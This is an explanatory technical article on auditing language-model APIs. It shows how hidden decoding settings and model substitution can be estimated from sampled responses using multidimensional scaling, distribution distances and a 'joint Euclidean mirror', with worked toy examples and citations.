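# Recovering a language model's hidden decoding settings from its sampled outputs, and auditing deployed models with the result

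## What an API hides and what an auditor can sample

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most people use the largest models through a provider's API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), sending a prompt and getting text back. The provider chooses the decoding settings, which determine how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. These settings are temperature, truncation rules such as top-k and top-p, and repetition penalties. The provider can change them, or swap the model itself, without telling anyone, and a user who sees only text has no direct way to check.

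*Recovering manifold structure in LLM responses through a joint Euclidean mirror* (Baum, Acharyya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's decoding settings from its responses alone. The method samples many responses at known settings and measures the distances between the resulting distributions. Multidimensional scaling then converts these distances into coordinates, so that each distribution becomes a point in a low-dimensional space. The same procedure places responses from an unknown setting among these points, and their position gives an estimate of the setting. Whether this works depends first on how the settings affect the text.

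### From logits to a sampled word

At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With logits z and temperature T, token i gets

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a vocabulary has three words, with logits of 2 for "red", 1 for "blue" and 0 for "green". At temperature T = 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of .665, .245 and .090. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every logit, and raises the probability of "red" to .867. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1. Engineers call this limit greedy decoding, and most APIs write it as temperature 0. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third.

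Truncation removes words from the draw. Top-p with p = 0.9 ranks the words by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities sum to at least 0.9. "Red" has probability .665, and adding "blue" brings the sum to .910, so top-p removes "green" and rescales the other two to .731 and .269. Top-k with k = 2 gives the same result here, so no number of samples from this one step could distinguish the two rules.

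| Settings | red | blue | green | red ÷ blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | .665 | .245 | .090 | 2.72 |
| T = 0.5 | .867 | .117 | .016 | 7.39 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | .731 | .269 | 0 | 2.72 |
| T = 1, repetition penalty 1.1, "red" already used | .624 | .275 | .101 | 2.27 |

The last column matters most for an auditor. Truncation removes some tokens but keeps the probability ratios among the rest, while temperature changes those ratios. An auditor can therefore look for truncation in the words that never appear, and for temperature in the relative frequencies of the words that do. At low temperature, though, a missing word is weak evidence of truncation. Without truncation, fifty draws in a row would all miss "green" less than 1% of the time at T = 1, but about 45% of the time at T = 0.5.

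A repetition penalty usually divides the positive logits of tokens that have already appeared by a constant and multiplies their negative logits by the same constant. With a penalty of 1.1, if "red" has already appeared, its logit falls from 2 to 1.82. The ratio of the probabilities of "blue" and "green" does not change if neither has appeared. Because the penalty depends on earlier tokens, its effect builds up over a long answer and may be invisible in a one-word reply.

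The settings also interact. Suppose a service uses T = 0.5 and top-p 0.85. If the software applies temperature first, "red" is the only possible word. If it truncates first, "blue" also remains possible, with a probability of .119. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of poor practices in software that calls language models, lists setting temperature together with top-p or top-k as a fault in itself, partly because the exact meaning of these controls varies between providers.

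The software appends each drawn token to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next token. A different word early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

### Why the hidden settings matter

Decoding settings can differ even when nobody is trying to hide them. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) report the defaults that common serving frameworks apply when the caller specifies nothing. For the same Llama-3.2-1B model, Ollama used temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9, top-k 40 and a repetition penalty of 1.1. vLLM used temperature 1.0 with no truncation and no penalty, and Hugging Face's library used temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50. The defaults of hosted services are harder to determine. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, ran nine models at their providers' defaults and could list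 those defaults only where documentation existed. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues warn that default temperatures may also change over time, so a program that doesn't set the temperature can start behaving differently with no change to its code. The documented temperature may also differ from the one used in the softmax. For its V3 model, DeepSeek converts an API temperature of 1.0 to a model temperature of 0.3, which would raise the probability of "red" in the toy vocabulary from .665 to .964.

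Evaluation scores can change substantially as a result. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical models with greedy decoding on five inference engines (the programs that execute a trained model) and a reference implementation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% in the reference implementation and 61.87% in Ollama. Switching off Ollama's default repetition penalty closed much of the gap, raising the score by 11.67 points. Readers of published results often cannot check for such effects. Of 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and provided no code, only 36% named the engine.

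Safety test results also depend on the inference engine and decoding settings. Pape and colleagues found that the same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points with the engine. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had another model label each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. A single response agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. A safety test that samples one response per prompt at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence about a service that runs at 1.0.

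Not every hidden setting affects every score. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) varied temperature between 0 and 0.7 and top-p between 0.9 and 0.95 for four commercial models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. None of the eight sweeps changed accuracy significantly. Masoudian and colleagues found that the variance of scores across frameworks was .00112 with matched sampling settings and .00190 when each framework used all its own defaults. But with default sampling and a common answer length of 256 tokens, it was only .00118. vLLM stops after 16 tokens by default and Ollama has no limit, so most of the extra variance probably comes from truncated answers and little from temperature. An auditor who checks only benchmark accuracy could miss a temperature change that is obvious from the wording of the answers.

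### The response distribution

An auditor samples from a served model's response distribution, which is the probability distribution of its answers to one fixed prompt under fixed settings. If the toy model stops after one word, its response distribution is a row of the table above, and the auditor can estimate it by counting. Real answers run to sentences or pages and seldom repeat exactly, so counting fails. The auditor can instead use a text embedding, a fixed function that maps any text to a vector, usually so that texts with similar content land close together. Baum and colleagues write F_x for the distribution of these vectors under settings x, and they treat each answer's vector as an independent draw from it. If the answers under two settings differ only in something the embedding ignores, such as punctuation, the two distributions of vectors are identical and the auditor can't use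 them to tell the settings apart.

The distribution of responses depends on the whole service, not just the model. Wang and colleagues divide the path from prompt to displayed answer into nine layers, including request routing, hidden instructions, the sampling configuration, the serving software, the model weights and output processing. They could hold some layers fixed and vary others, but they could not observe the serving software or the exact weights. They also sent identical prompts through APIs and the matching chat products, and accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. Samples from an API may therefore not show how the chat product behaves.

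To interpret a cloud of points, the auditor compares it with a reference grid, which is a set of known settings at which the auditor has collected labelled responses. For one prompt, Baum and colleagues crossed nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 with nine versions of an instruction inside the prompt and gathered 100 answers at each of the 81 combinations. Building such a grid requires setting the temperature, which is no longer always possible. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, requests with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k return an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

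### What the auditor can see

An auditor with text-only access, like an ordinary customer, can send prompts and read the answers, repeating this as often as the budget and rate limits allow. Embedding methods make the most sense in this case. The auditor may not even know which service is answering. Of the 200 inference systems that Pape and colleagues counted in January 2026, 28 were routers or aggregators, which pass requests on to other providers. Two consecutive answers may therefore come from different machines running different software.

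Some APIs also return token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its leading candidates at each step. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reported a limit of 20 per token for OpenAI's API. Such a limit usually excludes little of the total probability. Across 180,000 tokens from an open Mistral model at temperature 1, the median probability left outside the top ten candidates was below one in ten thousand.

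OpenAI's API and vLLM typically compute the token probabilities they report from the raw logits, as if T were 1, whatever temperature the service uses to draw the token. A toy service running at T = 0.5 would report .665, .245 and .090 while answering "red" 87% of the time. An auditor can't infer the temperature from the reported probabilities alone, but can by comparing them with the frequencies of the sampled words. The natural logarithm of the red-to-blue ratio is 1 in the reported probabilities and 2 in the observed frequencies, so T = 1/2 = 0.5.

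To compute the advertised model's logits and generate reference answers at any setting, an auditor needs published weights or a trusted copy of the model, and enough computing power to run it. Even then, an honest service's answers may not match the auditor's word for word, because inference engines round numbers differently. Pape and colleagues found that small numerical differences could build up across a model's layers until a different token ranked first. An audit that required an exact match would therefore wrongly flag honest providers.

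### What the auditor may ask

An auditor may want to estimate which setting is in use. The estimate is a number, such as T = 0.5, with a margin of error, and making it requires a reference grid or the model's probabilities.

An auditor with a more modest aim can check whether anything has changed by comparing this month's answers to a prompt with last month's. This requires no grid and no knowledge of the model, but it doesn't identify the cause of a change.

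The question with the most money at stake is probably whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. Model substitution means serving a different model or an altered version of the advertised one, such as a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computation.

Suppose the frequency of "red" in the toy vocabulary rises from .665 to .867, and the frequencies of "blue" and "green" fall to match. With enough samples, an auditor can establish that something has changed. But a model with logits 2, 1 and 0 at T = 0.5 gives each word the same probability as a model with logits 4, 2 and 0 at T = 1, so the auditor can't tell from this prompt alone whether the provider lowered the temperature or replaced the model.

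A yes-or-no test can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, flagging a service that is honest or unchanged, or it can miss a real deviation. Power is the probability that the test detects a real deviation, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Suppose the provider promises T = 1, and the auditor collects 20 one-word answers and raises the alarm if 17 or more are "red". An honest service raises the alarm about 6% of the time, and a service secretly running at T = 0.5 raises it 73% of the time. Raising the threshold to 18 cuts false alarms to under 2%, but power drops to 49%. More data eases the trade-off. With 100 answers and a threshold of 76, false alarms stay near 3% and power exceeds 99%.

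These figures hold only if the auditor knows the exact probabilities an honest service would produce and is testing for a single alternative. Neither condition is met with long answers and a closed model, so the auditor must estimate from samples how much an honest service varies before calling any difference suspicious.

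## From pairwise dissimilarities to coordinates

To judge how much answers vary between settings, an auditor first needs a dissimilarity, a number for how far apart two response distributions are. Baum and colleagues sampled 81 combinations of temperature and instruction. These make 3,240 pairs, and few people could find a pattern in a table of that size. Classical multidimensional scaling represents the distributions as points whose distances approximate the dissimilarities. How close the approximation can be depends on which dissimilarity the auditor chooses.

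### Classical multidimensional scaling

The method comes from psychology. In 1938 Gale Young and Alston Householder showed how to tell whether a table of distances could come from points in Euclidean space and, if so, how to recover the points. Warren Torgerson turned this into a practical scaling procedure in 1952, and John Gower developed it further in 1966 as principal coordinates analysis.

The procedure starts from a symmetric table D of dissimilarities among n distributions, with zeros on the diagonal. If the distributions correspond to points x_1, ..., x_n, then the squared distance between two of them is

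d_ij² = |x_i|² + |x_j|² − 2 x_i·x_j.

The useful part is the dot product x_i·x_j, because a full set of dot products determines the points up to rotation and reflection. The other two terms each depend on one point only. Subtracting the row and column means from the squared table, and adding back the overall mean, removes them and puts the origin at the average of the points. This step is double centring. Multiplying by −½ then leaves the dot products:

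B = −½ H D² H, where H = I − (1/n) 1 1ᵀ.

Here D² is the table with each entry squared, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones.

An eigendecomposition of B then finds perpendicular directions in which the points spread out. The eigenvalue of each direction is the sum of the points' squared coordinates along it. Multiplying a unit-length eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the points' coordinates along that direction. To draw a map in c dimensions, the auditor keeps the c largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.

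Suppose an auditor samples a service at a low, a middle and a high temperature. The dissimilarity is 1 between low and middle, 2 between middle and high, and 3 between low and high. The squares are 1, 4 and 9, the row means of the squared table are 10/3, 5/3 and 13/3, and the overall mean is 28/9. The low–middle entry of B is therefore −½(1 − 10/3 − 5/3 + 28/9) = 4/9. The same formula gives the other entries.

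| B | low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 16/9 | 4/9 | −20/9 |
| middle | 4/9 | 1/9 | −5/9 |
| high | −20/9 | −5/9 | 25/9 |

Every row is a multiple of (−4, −1, 5), so B has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals the sum of its diagonal, 42/9. The unit eigenvector is (−4, −1, 5)/√42, and multiplying it by √(42/9) gives positions of −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3. These are 1, 2 and 3 apart, as required. One dimension is enough because 1 + 2 = 3. *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited* (Mardia and Riley, 2021) gives a shortcut for points on a line. The single non-zero eigenvalue is the sum of the squared distances divided by n, here (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3 = 42/9.

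The positions 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3 fit the table equally well, and so do 0, 1 and 3. In two or more dimensions, the auditor can also rotate the whole map without changing any distance, so *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025) proves its accuracy guarantees only up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection. The auditor therefore needs labelled points from the reference grid to tell which end of the map corresponds to high temperature. The auditor also can't compare two months by laying one map over the other, since the software may have flipped one of them. It is easier to put both months' answers in one table and scale them together.

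With real answers, B usually has many non-zero eigenvalues, and the auditor must decide how many to keep. For any given number of dimensions, classical scaling minimises strain, the sum of squared differences between the entries of B and the dot products of the mapped points. A common rule of thumb is to list the eigenvalues in decreasing order and stop where they level off.

### Dissimilarities that no Euclidean space can hold

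Some tables of dissimilarities don't correspond to any set of points in Euclidean space. Adams, Blumstein and Kassab (2019), in *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces*, give an example with a centre at distance 1 from each of three leaves, and the leaves at distance 2 from one another. The leaves would have to form an equilateral triangle with the centre at the midpoint of all three sides, which is impossible in any number of dimensions.

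Classical scaling still runs on this table, but B has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and −1/4. (Adams and colleagues print different values because their matrix has a misprint in its third row.) Each eigenvalue should be the sum of squared coordinates along one axis, so no real coordinates can produce a negative one. The diagonal of B already shows the problem, since the centre's squared distance from the average of the points is −3/16. Dropping the negative eigenvalue gives a flat map with the leaves in the right places and the centre in the middle of their triangle, 1.155 from each leaf instead of 1.

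A table violates the rules of Euclidean distance more obviously when a detour is shorter than the direct route. Mardia and Riley scaled the journey times between five railway stations in Yorkshire, including the wait for the next train. Headingley to York took 71 minutes, although Headingley to Leeds took 23 and Leeds to York 31. The eigenvalues were 3210, 1439, 61, 0 and −964, and a two-dimensional map uses only the first two. Omitting a positive eigenvalue makes some distances too short, and omitting a negative one makes some too long. On the map, Headingley and Horsforth were 7.1 apart instead of 11, mainly because of the omitted 61, and Leeds and York were 45.5 apart instead of 31, mainly because of the omitted −964.

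Adding dimensions can therefore make a map worse. If the auditor keeps every positive eigenvalue, only negative ones are omitted, so every distance on the map is at least as long as its dissimilarity. Removing a small positive dimension can partly cancel this excess, and Tsang and Pereira (2014) showed in *Taking all positive eigenvectors is suboptimal in classical multidimensional scaling* that doing so can reduce the error. In *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2021) found that for tables with many negative eigenvalues, the error in the squared distances first fell and then rose as they added dimensions. Classifiers that used the coordinates also became less accurate, including one that copied the label of the nearest point, much as an auditor might read a hidden setting off nearby reference points.

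The negative eigenvalues may also contain useful information. *Multi-Dimensional Scaling on Groups* (2018) describes how to keep them by computing squared distance as the sum of squared differences along the positive directions minus the sum along the negative ones. This reproduces the original table exactly, but two different points can be at distance zero, unlike on an ordinary map.

An alternative is to fit the distances directly. Raw stress is the sum, over all pairs, of the squared difference between the distance on the map and the dissimilarity:

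Σ (|z_i − z_j| − d_ij)².

For the centre and three leaves, the classical map has a raw stress of .072, counting each pair once. Shrinking the triangle slightly, so that the centre is 1.116 from each leaf and the leaves are 1.933 apart, lowers the stress to .054. Every distance is now wrong, but the largest error is smaller than before.

Raw stress has no closed-form solution, so software has to search for the best map iteratively. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) use this criterion in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* and note that two equally good maps may differ by more than a rotation, reflection or shift. Baum and colleagues use classical scaling instead. If the dissimilarities are exactly Euclidean and the map has enough dimensions, both criteria give the same configuration with no error, so the choice matters most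 when the dissimilarities don't fit exactly.

### Comparing average answers

One way to guarantee a fit is to compute the dissimilarities from points. The data kernel perspective space (DKPS) does this by comparing average answers. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*. The auditor sends the same m prompts to each of n models (the same model at two temperatures can count as two), collects r answers to each prompt, and converts every answer to a vector with a text embedding. Each model is then represented by a matrix with m rows, where each row is the average of the r vectors for one prompt.

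The distance between two models, called the model mean discrepancy, is the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), divided by a constant that depends on m. If the embedding has p dimensions, each matrix is a point with m × p coordinates, and the norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two such points. Sampling error moves the points, but the distances between them are still Euclidean, so B can't have negative eigenvalues except from rounding error.

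However, averages discard everything else about the distribution. Suppose an embedding's single coordinate measures how favourable an answer is. At one setting, half the answers score −1 and half score 1; at another, half score −2 and half score 2. Both averages are 0, so the mean discrepancy is 0 however many answers the auditor collects. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to interpret their guarantees for properties that don't depend on mean discrepancies.

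Temperature can change the spread of answers, so missing such changes is a serious weakness when recovering it. But temperature often changes the average embedding too. In the toy vocabulary of "red", "blue" and "green", suppose the embedding gives each word its own axis. The average vector is then the list of the three probabilities, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves that vector by 0.25. This average contains the whole response distribution, so the auditor loses no information by using it. But an embedding of long answers has far fewer dimensions than there are possible answers, so different distributions can have the same average.

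### The effect of adding prompts

The scaling factor in the DKPS distance has changed over time. Both 2024 papers divide the Frobenius norm by m, the number of prompts, while Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues divide it by √m. If two models' average answers differ by 0.3 on every prompt, the norm is 0.3√m. Dividing by √m gives 0.3 for any number of prompts, but dividing by m gives 0.3/√m, which shrinks as the auditor adds prompts.

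| Prompts | Norm ÷ m | Norm ÷ √m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .300 | .300 |
| 100 | .030 | .300 |
| 10,000 | .003 | .300 |

For a fixed set of prompts, the choice between dividing by m and by √m only changes the scale of the map. Dividing by m gives smaller distances, but it shrinks the sampling errors by the same factor, so the map is no more precise. The choice matters when an auditor compares maps made with different numbers of prompts, or applies a theorem in which m grows without limit. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues assume that the embedding is bounded, so no answer's vector can exceed some fixed length. The norm then grows no faster than √m, and dividing it by m sends every distance to zero. All the models converge to the same point, which makes the guarantee that the estimated map approaches the true one nearly trivial. Dividing by √m gives the root-mean-square difference per prompt, which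 can stay above zero.

The newer scaling hasn't fully replaced the old one. Browder, Duh and colleagues (2026) still divide by m in *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models*.

Even with the √m scaling, adding uninformative prompts can shrink a measured difference. Suppose changing a setting moves the average answer by 0.3 on each of 10 prompts and has no effect on 90 others. The distance is 0.3 with only the first 10 prompts and 0.3 × √(10/100) ≈ 0.095 with all 100. An auditor who wants to detect a temperature change should therefore prefer prompts whose answers change with temperature.

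Ordinary DKPS also requires every model to answer the same prompts. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes this requirement with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two prompts are. The kernel weights each comparison between answers by the similarity of their prompts, and classical scaling produces the map as before. DKPS is the special case in which only answers to identical prompts are compared. An auditor could use this version to compare old logs from a service with a reference grid built from other prompts, although any difference would partly reflect the prompts.

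### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

To detect a change in spread, the auditor needs a dissimilarity that compares whole distributions. The energy distance compares the typical gap between answers from different settings with the typical gap between answers from the same setting. Let X and X′ be two independent answers (as vectors) at one setting, and let Y and Y′ be two at another. The squared energy distance is

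2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E denotes an average over random answers. In the example with answers at ±1 and ±2, the average gap between settings is 2, and the average gaps within them are 1 and 2. The squared energy distance is 2 × 2 − 1 − 2 = 1, although the means are identical. According to *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025), a study of distances between distributions, Gábor Székely introduced the idea in lectures in the mid-1980s. The energy distance is zero only when two distributions are identical, as *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026) sets out, so with enough answers it can detect any difference that the text embedding preserves.

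It also always embeds in Euclidean space, because its square is of negative type. A squared dissimilarity is of negative type if, for any set of distributions and any weights c_i that add up to zero,

Σ c_i c_j d_ij² ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all i and j. For such weights, the double centring has no effect on the sum, so Σ c_i c_j B_ij equals −½ Σ c_i c_j d_ij². Negative type therefore means exactly that B has no negative eigenvalue. The centre and three leaves fail the test: with weights of 1 on each leaf and −3 on the centre, the sum is 24 − 18 = 6. In *Computational Optimal Transport*, Peyré and Cuturi (2018) give the general result, which goes back to Isaac Schoenberg in 1938. A distance embeds in a Hilbert space, which is a Euclidean space with possibly infinitely many dimensions, if and only if its square is of negative type. Any finite set of n points in such a space fits into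 n − 1 dimensions.

The maximum mean discrepancy also explains why the energy distance embeds. A kernel on answers implicitly maps each answer's vector to a point in a larger space, where the dot product of two points equals their kernel score. The maximum mean discrepancy is the distance in that space between the average points of two distributions, so it embeds for the same reason as the mean discrepancy of DKPS. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) shows that the energy distance is, up to a constant factor, a maximum mean discrepancy for a kernel built from the distances between vectors.

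If the auditor squares the gaps in the formula before averaging them, the terms for spread cancel and only the difference between the means remains. For the ±1 and ±2 example, the result is 10 − 2 − 8 = 0. The mean discrepancy is thus a limiting case of the same family. Unlike the energy distance, the common Gaussian kernel requires the auditor to choose a bandwidth, the scale at which two answers count as similar.

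*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) combines energy distances across many prompts by squaring the distance for each prompt, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Sums of functions of negative type are also of negative type, so the combined distance still embeds.

But it may need many dimensions. A third setting, with answers at −3 and 3, is at energy distance 1 from the second setting and √2 from the first. The first and second are also 1 apart, so the three points form a right angle, even though the answers moved outward by equal steps. In this family, the energy distance between ±a and ±b is √|a − b|, so every further step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and ten evenly spaced settings need nine dimensions. The effect is strong here because each distribution has only two possible values. For smooth distributions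 that overlap heavily, the energy distance grows roughly in proportion to a small change in the setting, and the path bends much less.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With two samples of equal size, the auditor pairs each answer in one with an answer in the other. For the distance of order p, the auditor chooses the pairing that minimises the average pth power of the distance between partners. W1 is therefore the smallest possible average distance, and W2 is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance. Baum and colleagues recommend Wasserstein distances because they reflect the spread and shape of the answers as well as their average, but they stress that their framework allows other choices.

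Turning ±1 into ±2 moves each half of the answers by 1, so W1 and W2 both equal 1. From ±1 to ±3, they both equal 2. The Wasserstein distance puts the three settings on a straight line, as an auditor looking for a single temperature axis would hope.

| Dissimilarity | ±1 to ±2 | ±2 to ±3 | ±1 to ±3 | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean discrepancy | 0 | 0 | 0 | One point |
| Energy distance | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | Right angle |
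| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | 2 | Straight line |

Normal distributions in one dimension also behave well. In one dimension the cheapest plan pairs the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. Two normal variables with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ can therefore be written as μ₁ + σ₁Z and μ₂ + σ₂Z, with the same standard normal Z. Their squared difference is (μ₁ − μ₂ + (σ₁ − σ₂)Z)². Since Z has mean 0 and variance 1, averaging gives

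W2² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Each distribution is a point whose coordinates are its mean and standard deviation, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between two points. If two settings differ by 3 in the mean and 4 in the standard deviation, they are 5 apart. A setting that only widens the distribution moves the point along the standard deviation axis, which would not change the difference in means.

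W2 embeds for all distributions on a line (with finite variance), because it equals the ordinary distance between their lists of sorted values. W1 doesn't embed for all of them. Suppose that at a baseline setting a third of the answers are at 0, a third at 10 and a third at 20. Three other settings each move a different one of these groups up by 3. Each is at W1 distance 1 from the baseline, since a third of the answers move by 3, and any two of the three are 2 apart. These are the same distances as in the centre with three leaves, so they don't embed. *Coarse embeddings of quotients by finite group actions* (2023) cites the result that W1 on a line is of negative type, which means that its square root embeds.

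W2 also fails in two dimensions. Let one coordinate be the tone of an answer and the other its length, each running from 0 to 1. At setting A, half the answers are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). At setting B, half are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). The distance from A to B is 1, and two routes are equally short: changing every answer's tone or changing every answer's length. The distributions halfway along the two routes are each ½ from A and ½ from B, but .71 from each other. In Euclidean space two points have only one midpoint, so no Euclidean map can reproduce these distances. Classical scaling of the four distributions gives eigenvalues of ½, ¼, 0 and −⅛, and the two-dimensional map built from the positive eigenvalues overstates the four distances of ½ by 22%.

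Peyré and Cuturi use a similar construction to prove that W1 and W2 both fail in two or more dimensions. They take the 35 distributions that place probability on the corners of a square in multiples of a quarter, and show that the table of distances between them has an eigenvalue of the wrong sign. In three or more dimensions, the failure is more severe for every order above 1. *Coarse embeddability of Wasserstein space and the space of persistence diagrams* (2023) reports a theorem by Alexandr Andoni, Assaf Naor and Ofer Neiman that rules out even a very loose embedding that only has to keep nearby distributions fairly close and distant ones fairly far apart. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so these results apply to them.

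The theorems concern the space of all distributions, but an auditor maps only those that a few settings produce. If a setting shifts the whole cloud of answers without changing its shape, W2 equals the length of the shift and the family embeds exactly. The family also embeds exactly if the clouds are normal and a setting only shifts and stretches them along fixed perpendicular axes. Baum and colleagues assume that their family of response distributions embeds exactly in a few dimensions. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong and defend it with evidence from model responses.

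An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the assumption can use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the vectors onto many lines, computes the squared W2 distance on each line and takes the square root of the average. The squared distance on each line is of negative type, so the average is too, and the sliced distance can always be embedded in Euclidean space. With the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the auditor should inspect all the eigenvalues of B before trusting the map. Sampling error alone can make some of them slightly negative, but a negative eigenvalue comparable in size to those the auditor keeps means that some distances on the map are substantially wrong.

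## Reading an unknown setting off the embedded surface

Once the reference settings are on a map, an auditor can add a batch of answers from a service whose settings are unknown and estimate those settings from the batch's position. The estimate can be wrong if two settings share a position or if the service runs a model the auditor never sampled.

### From networks in time to decoding settings

The idea comes from research on networks that change over time. Athreya, Lubberts and colleagues (2022) studied email traffic within a large company from January 2019 to December 2020 in *Euclidean mirrors and dynamics in network time series*. They estimated how much the network differed between each pair of dates, then applied classical scaling to these distances to get a point for each date. The points followed a smooth curve until spring 2020, then moved sharply when staff began working from home.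 They called such a curve a Euclidean mirror because the distances between its points reflect the distances between the networks. A follow-up, *Euclidean mirrors and first-order changepoints in network time series* (2024), proved that the method can locate changepoints in processes whose mirror is piecewise linear, as the number of observation times grows within a fixed period.

Baum and colleagues replace time with a vector of settings x, such as temperature and top-p, and the networks with response distributions F_x. Their joint Euclidean mirror is a continuous map f from settings to points in c dimensions, such that

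|f(x) − f(x′)| = D(F_x, F_x′)

for every pair of settings, where D is the chosen dissimilarity. One setting gives a curve and two give a surface. If such a map exists, the family of distributions is exactly Euclidean realizable in c dimensions.

The earlier theory assumed only that each distance on the curve differs from the true one by at most a constant times the gap in time, because exact agreement is "seldom the case", as Athreya and colleagues put it. Their error bound for the estimated mirror therefore includes the absolute values of all the eigenvalues that the map omits, and more data doesn't shrink that term. Baum and colleagues reuse the proof of this bound, but they assume exact realizability, which makes the omitted eigenvalues zero. If the dissimilarities between real answers are only approximately Euclidean, an auditor who keeps adding samples will approach a slightly distorted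 map.

### The recovery procedure

The auditor collects n answers at each of m reference settings, and n more from the service under audit. The auditor then measures the dissimilarity between every pair of these m + 1 samples and records the results in a table, with the service in the last row. Classical scaling converts the table into m + 1 points, one for each sample. The auditor fits a surface through the m reference points and finds the setting whose point on the surface is closest to the service's point.

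In the earlier example, the low, middle and high temperatures lay on a line with gaps of 1 and 2. Suppose these temperatures are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a sample from the service has a dissimilarity of 2 from the low-temperature sample and 1 from each of the others. Scaling all four samples together puts the references at −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5 and the service at 0.5. The service is halfway between middle and high, so its estimated temperature is 0.65.

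This estimate assumes that the position changes at a steady rate between two neighbouring references. For two settings, Baum and colleagues make the same assumption within triangles. A Delaunay triangulation divides the grid of settings into triangles so that no grid point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. Each point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the fitted surface places it at the same weighted average of the corners' map positions. In their grid of temperatures and instruction weights, for example, a temperature of 0.53 with a weight of 42% lies in the triangle with corners (0.5, 40%), (0.6, 40%) and (0.5, 50%). Its predicted position is 0.5 times the first corner's position plus 0.3 times the second's and 0.2 times the third's. The auditor can instead fit B-splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, but the consistency theorems cover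 only the triangulation.

An estimate cannot lie outside the reference grid, and Baum and colleagues' grid stopped at a temperature of 0.9. According to La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, typical defaults run from 0.6 to 1.0, and the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic give 1.0. A service with a default of 1.0 would therefore lie outside that grid, and the procedure would report at most 0.9.

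Baum and colleagues first tested recovery on simulated data with a known mirror. Each setting was a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, that determined a normal distribution with mean 2(0.1 + x₁)² and standard deviation 2(0.1 + x₂)². With the W2 distance, the mirror is the mean plotted against the standard deviation. They used 100 settings, removed the label from one at a time and estimated it from the rest. Ten draws per setting already gave informative estimates, and 10,000 gave nearly perfect ones.

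### When the estimate converges

Their Theorem 3 states that recovery is consistent. If the true setting x* is fixed and lies within the grid, then for any margin ε > 0, the probability that the estimate x̂ misses x* by more than ε tends to zero as m and n grow:

P(|x̂ − x*| > ε) → 0.

The theorem assumes exact realizability, so an undistorted map exists. It also requires n to grow fast enough relative to m, because errors would otherwise accumulate as the table of dissimilarities grows. The settings and the dissimilarities must stay within fixed bounds, and the cth eigenvalue of B must grow at least in proportion to m. This last condition keeps the average spread along the thinnest axis from shrinking to zero, since that axis would then contain mostly noise.

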